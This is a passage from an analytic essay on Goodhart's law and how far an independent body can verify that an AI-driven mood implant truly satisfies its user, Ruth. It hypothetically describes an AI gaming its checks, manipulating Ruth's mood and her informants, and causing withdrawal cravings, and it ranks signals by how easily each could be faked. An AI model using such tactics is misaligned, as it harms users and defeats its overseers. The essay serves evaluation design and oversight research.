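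In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, selection moves into conditions where the old relationship between a measure and its target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that misread wind speeds above their design limit. Researchers might test the five signals on thousands of people with ordinary moods and still not know how they behave under a pattern that nobody has received before. *Embedded Agency* adds that this failure is hard to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

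Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so they apply whenever the system chooses among interventions. When the system acts on Ruth or her friends, the causal effect also applies, in which an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher who changes students' grades makes the grades useless as a measure of learning. A system that rewrote the summary of Ruth's diary would make the diary useless as a measure in the same way. Raising her cheerfulness is subtler, because cheerfulness normally contributes both to her satisfaction and to what she says about it. Once the system sets her cheerfulness directly, her reports track the rest of her life less closely.

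The adversarial form can use any of these mechanisms, but it requires someone whose goals differ from the observer's. A company would be an adversary if it searched for patterns to fool the body, but it might also arrive at the same pattern innocently because it trusted the checks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) noted that the AI models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their measure deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

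None of this makes every measure harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, and that developers should therefore validate a measure under the pressure it will face. For the five signals, that would mean training a system to produce them in volunteers and then checking whether the volunteers are really satisfied. That check would require better evidence that the system can't influence, and researchers who had such evidence could use it to assess Ruth directly.

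### What pressure does to the numbers

In the earlier example, 70% of satisfied people and 20% of inert people show the better signal. Suppose pressure by any route raises the inert share to 65% while the satisfied share stays at 70%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3.5 to about 1.08, and seeing the signal raises the estimated chance of satisfaction from 50% to 52% instead of 78%.

An observer who doesn't know about the pressure will keep using the old ratio of 3.5. If all five independent signals are present, that ratio gives a 99.8% chance that Ruth is satisfied, whereas the new ratio gives 59%.

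A failed check may still be useful after a pass has become nearly worthless. This depends on how often satisfied people fail.

| Satisfied people who pass | Inert people who pass | Chance of satisfaction after a pass | Ratio for a failure | Chance of satisfaction after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 78% | 0.375 | 27% |
| 70% | 65% | 52% | 0.86 | 46% |
| 99% | 90% | 52% | 0.1 | 9% |

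A pass is equally uninformative in the last two rows. But when 99% of satisfied people and 90% of inert people pass, a failure is ten times as common among the inert, so the observer should take it very seriously. When the rates are 70% and 65%, a failure means little because many satisfied people also fail for ordinary reasons.

It is therefore worth including some easy checks that almost every satisfied person would pass, such as whether Ruth can name one thing that annoyed her this month. These checks catch only one inert person in ten, but they are fairly robust to the system's influence. If the system raised the pass rate among inert people from 90% to 98%, a failure would still lower the estimate to 33%. To make failures uninformative, the system would have to help almost every inert user pass.

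Pressure also changes what a good result is evidence of. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik model people who differ both in their natural behaviour and in how easily they can exaggerate it. As the stakes rise, observed behaviour becomes more informative about people's ability to exaggerate and less informative about their natural behaviour. If two companies compete for a licence and one has more users who pass, the licensing body may mainly have learned which company has the more capable AI.

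### Which signal would be hardest to fake

Biologists and economists have long asked why signals stay honest when the sender could gain by cheating. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) explains that signals stay honest because of what senders could lose by cheating. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that honest signals can place no burden on the sender, or even benefit it. This work rejects the biologist Amotz Zahavi's earlier handicap principle, which held that an honest signal must burden the sender, as a peacock's tail does.

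The economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling has a similar condition. A signal can separate good candidates from bad ones if strengthening it slightly is less of a burden for the good candidates. *The Handicap Principle* makes the same distinction in biology, where the equations behind the best-known handicap model concern this added burden, not the total burden.

How informative a check is depends on how much harder its signal is to produce without real satisfaction than with it, not on how much effort the check takes overall. The body could require Ruth to fill in a two-hour questionnaire every week, but the hours would be wasted if an inert Ruth would fill it in just as readily. Practising the Bach suite is a better signal, because a satisfied Ruth might do it for pleasure, while a system that wanted an inert Ruth to practise would have to work at it.

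The following order therefore seems reasonable. It assumes that independent people keep the records and run any pause, and it separates answers given in the off state from hypothetical ones because the two differ so much.

| Signal, from hardest to easiest to fake | Easiest way to produce it without real satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Living by earlier values that take effort | Get her to achieve what she wrote down, though she no longer cares |
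| Off-state answers after a full washout | Cause a lasting craving, or changes that outlast the current |
| Judgements of several informants | Persuade each of them, or improve how she behaves around them |
| Pursuits she starts herself | Raise her drive slightly |
| Candid reports and hypothetical answers | Raise her mood |

Ruth's earlier values that take effort to fulfil come first because the record of them is fixed and fulfilling them depends on things the implant doesn't control. The system could make her ring her brother, but it couldn't make him answer or forgive her. Arranging a reconciliation, interesting work and a decent performance of the suite might be harder than making her life go well. Answers she gives with the implant off come second because it can't act on her while she gives them. They rank below her earlier values because it may be easy to cause a craving that affects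 her answers.

Informants rank in the middle on the assumption that persuading each of them separately takes work. That is true for a company with a small staff, but an AI system could talk to each of them separately with little extra effort. If such a system is doing the persuading, informants may belong below self-started pursuits. Candid reports and hypothetical answers come last because one change to Ruth's mood could produce both.

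This order ranks the signals by how easily the AI can manipulate them, not by how reliable they are. Many satisfied people give up their old ambitions, so they won't show the signal that is hardest to fake.

### Protections and their weak points

A record of Ruth's earlier values is safe from the AI only if she wrote it before the AI began to influence her, not just before the operation. If she had talked to the same company's chatbot for three years before writing her page, the chatbot may have helped shape what she wrote.

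A fixed record can also preserve mistakes. As an example of what they call reward lock-in, Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the start and serves them from then on. If the user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Lock-in is less serious if the body treats the page only as evidence, but a system rewarded for matching the page would have an incentive to keep Ruth from outgrowing it.

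An independent body could also keep its questions and timing secret, so that the system can't prepare Ruth for them. But the questions won't stay secret for long if thousands of users answer them and then tell the company's chatbot about their day. Publishing a decision rule is also sometimes better than hiding it. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) finds that publishing can help the decision-maker because it can intensify competition on the features that cause good results, where better candidates can compete more easily. The body might announce that it will check whether users have done the difficult things they wrote down, since a company that tried to pass that check might have to help users do them. It should keep secret any questions that users could easily be coached to answer.

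More precise monitoring can backfire for a related reason. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models an investor who watches a start-up's performance reports and can withdraw when an opportunity arises. A good start-up produces good reports naturally, while a bad one can pay to imitate them. If the investor can act quickly, a very precise report gives the bad start-up such a strong reason to imitate that the investor learns almost nothing. Delaying the investor's decisions sometimes helps, because it makes imitation less worthwhile. The bad start-up imitates hardest when its reputation is close to the point where the investor would withdraw. So if the body had begun to doubt the implant, a sudden improvement in users' results shouldn't reassure it too much.

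By this reasoning, the body might review the implant once a year instead of every week. But if Ruth is inert, she would then stay that way longer before anyone acted.

The body could also give the signals less weight in its decision. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik give the example of a decision-maker who keeps adjusting to manipulated data and ends up moving its decision by 0.7 points for every point of the score. It does better by committing to 0.6. People then manipulate less, and the data become informative enough to justify perhaps 0.75, but the decision-maker has to keep to 0.6. For the body, this would mean sometimes declining to act on evidence it believes. And if the AI's training rewards it only for the body's verdict, the AI may still have reason to shape the signals, even though they affect the verdict less.

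Confidants who have no contact with the AI are harder for it to influence directly, but they still talk to Ruth, who may repeat its explanations in her own words without realising where she got them. Such confidants may also become rare if most people consult AI systems about their families and their health. And confidants may learn less if others can hear what they are told. *Muddled Information* finds that showing people's behaviour to additional observers can make it less informative to the existing ones. If the cello teacher had to send the body a transcript, Ruth might start to choose her words more carefully.

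Agreeing on the suspension periods in advance stops the company from choosing a convenient week, but it also lets the system prepare for them. Random dates would help with that problem. However, if training favours patterns whose users ask for the implant back, it may still select patterns that cause severe and lasting withdrawal, even if nobody designed them that way. A longer pause would reveal some of these patterns, but it would be harder on people who are unwell without treatment.

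### Giving the AI no credit for changing her mind

All of these protections leave the system with an incentive to get around them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove that incentive. They divide the world into parts that a system may use to earn reward and "delicate" parts, such as people's preferences, that it shouldn't. Training then rewards the system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate parts.

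Their example is a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is so slow that the robot earns only 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push him into the river. An ordinary robot pushes him to earn the 10 points. Whatever the modified robot does, it calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path.

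The same approach would score the system by the verdict Ruth would have reached if the system hadn't altered her standards, so lowering them wouldn't raise its score.

This removes an incentive to manipulate her, but the system may still change her as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated article recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the recommendations' accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. They conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Someone's mood under direct electrical stimulation doesn't look stable in this sense.

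It is also hard to estimate the verdict Ruth would have reached. Beyond a single step, experiments without further assumptions can't identify the effects the method needs. Developers therefore have to simulate how her preferences would have developed or freeze them at an earlier point, and freezing them brings back lock-in.

A mood implant poses a further problem that a recommender doesn't, because its purpose is to change how Ruth feels. If the developers gave the system no credit for any effect that came through her feelings, it would get no credit for doing its job. They would have to reward it for improving her mood but not for the effect of that mood on how she judges her life. In practice nobody knows how to separate the two cleanly, and real satisfaction depends on both.

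### Whether enough signals could survive

Some information would probably remain, because the system has to get every signal right at once and the observer needs only one that it missed. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal, because their errors may partly cancel out. If five signals with a ratio of 1.08 each are too weak, adding more independent ones would help, but it would take 17 in total to match one unspoiled signal with a ratio of 3.5.

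The AI can influence all the signals at once. Suppose each of five signals appears independently in 70% of satisfied people and 20% of inert people, and the AI tries to make every user show all five. It succeeds with 30% of users, whether satisfied or inert, and has no effect on the rest. About 42% of satisfied people and 30% of inert people then show all five, a ratio of 1.4. Showing all five therefore raises the estimated chance that a user is satisfied from 50% to only 58%.

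A record with one of the five signals missing is much better evidence of satisfaction than a complete one. Exactly four signals appear in 25% of satisfied people and 0.4% of inert people, so a person with four has about a 98% chance of being satisfied. The missing signal suggests that the system failed to shape this person's record, so the other four are as informative as they would be without shaping. However, a more capable system could learn to leave one signal missing, which would weaken this evidence too.

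Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer mathematical support for both optimism and pessimism. They study an agent that pursues a fixed objective, defined by outcomes, which only approximates what its designers want. In their simplest case, each possible outcome is independently safe or unsafe, and only a few outcomes turn out to be attainable. To get safe results often enough, the designers must put at least this much information about their real preferences into the objective:

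information ≥ (1 / chance that a given outcome is attainable) × D

D measures how far the desired rate of safe results is from the rate among random attainable outcomes. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the designers want a safe result half the time, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits of information. If the chance is one in a billion, the objective needs a thousand times as much. If the objective contains too little information, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts at random, because it is good at reaching outcomes that score well but that nobody would want.

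The assumption that outcomes are independent may make the problem look harder than it is. If Ruth would hate a numb life in London, she would presumably hate one in Leeds too. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably remain enormous even if the agent could generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. Their result also concerns fixed objectives. They suggest that a system might instead keep learning people's preferences, though in Ruth's case the system could change the preferences it was learning from.

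Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that an objective containing very little information can still do some good if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. So a system that can only choose among five doctor-approved settings might use the five signals safely, while one that can invent any pattern would not. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that systems more able to influence people should face stricter requirements.

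The pessimistic argument applies to a system without such limits. Every signal comes from Ruth's behaviour, her friends' behaviour or her records, and a sufficiently capable system could produce any of them when the user is inert. If the system knows what observers look for and can produce those signals more easily than it can make her really satisfied, satisfied and inert users will end up looking the same. Every ratio is then 1, including the ratio for any combination of signals. A sixth signal wouldn't help, because the same argument applies to it. Ekmekci and colleagues prove something similar for their investor, who in the limit learns nothing useful from a sufficiently patient start-up.

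The weakest step is the assumption that faking is easier than helping. If faking a reconciliation, a career and a Bach suite is harder than helping Ruth achieve them, even a system that aimed only to pass the checks might help her. But faking could stop being harder as systems become more capable, and a system that can set her mood directly can already shape several of the signals without helping her. The argument also doesn't show that any existing system can shape all five signals.

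If a system could shape all of these signals, the chance that Ruth is satisfied would depend on the system's aim. Suppose an AI that aims at real satisfaction achieves it for 80% of its users, one that aims only at passing the checks achieves it for 10%, and every user of either system passes. An observer who is 90% confident that the system aims at real satisfaction should think there is a 73% chance that Ruth is satisfied, both before and after seeing her results. At 50% confidence, the chance would be 45%. Evidence about how developers trained the system, or about its internal workings, could therefore change the estimate even when evidence about Ruth could not. A system capable enough to shape all the signals about her might also be able to shape some of that evidence.
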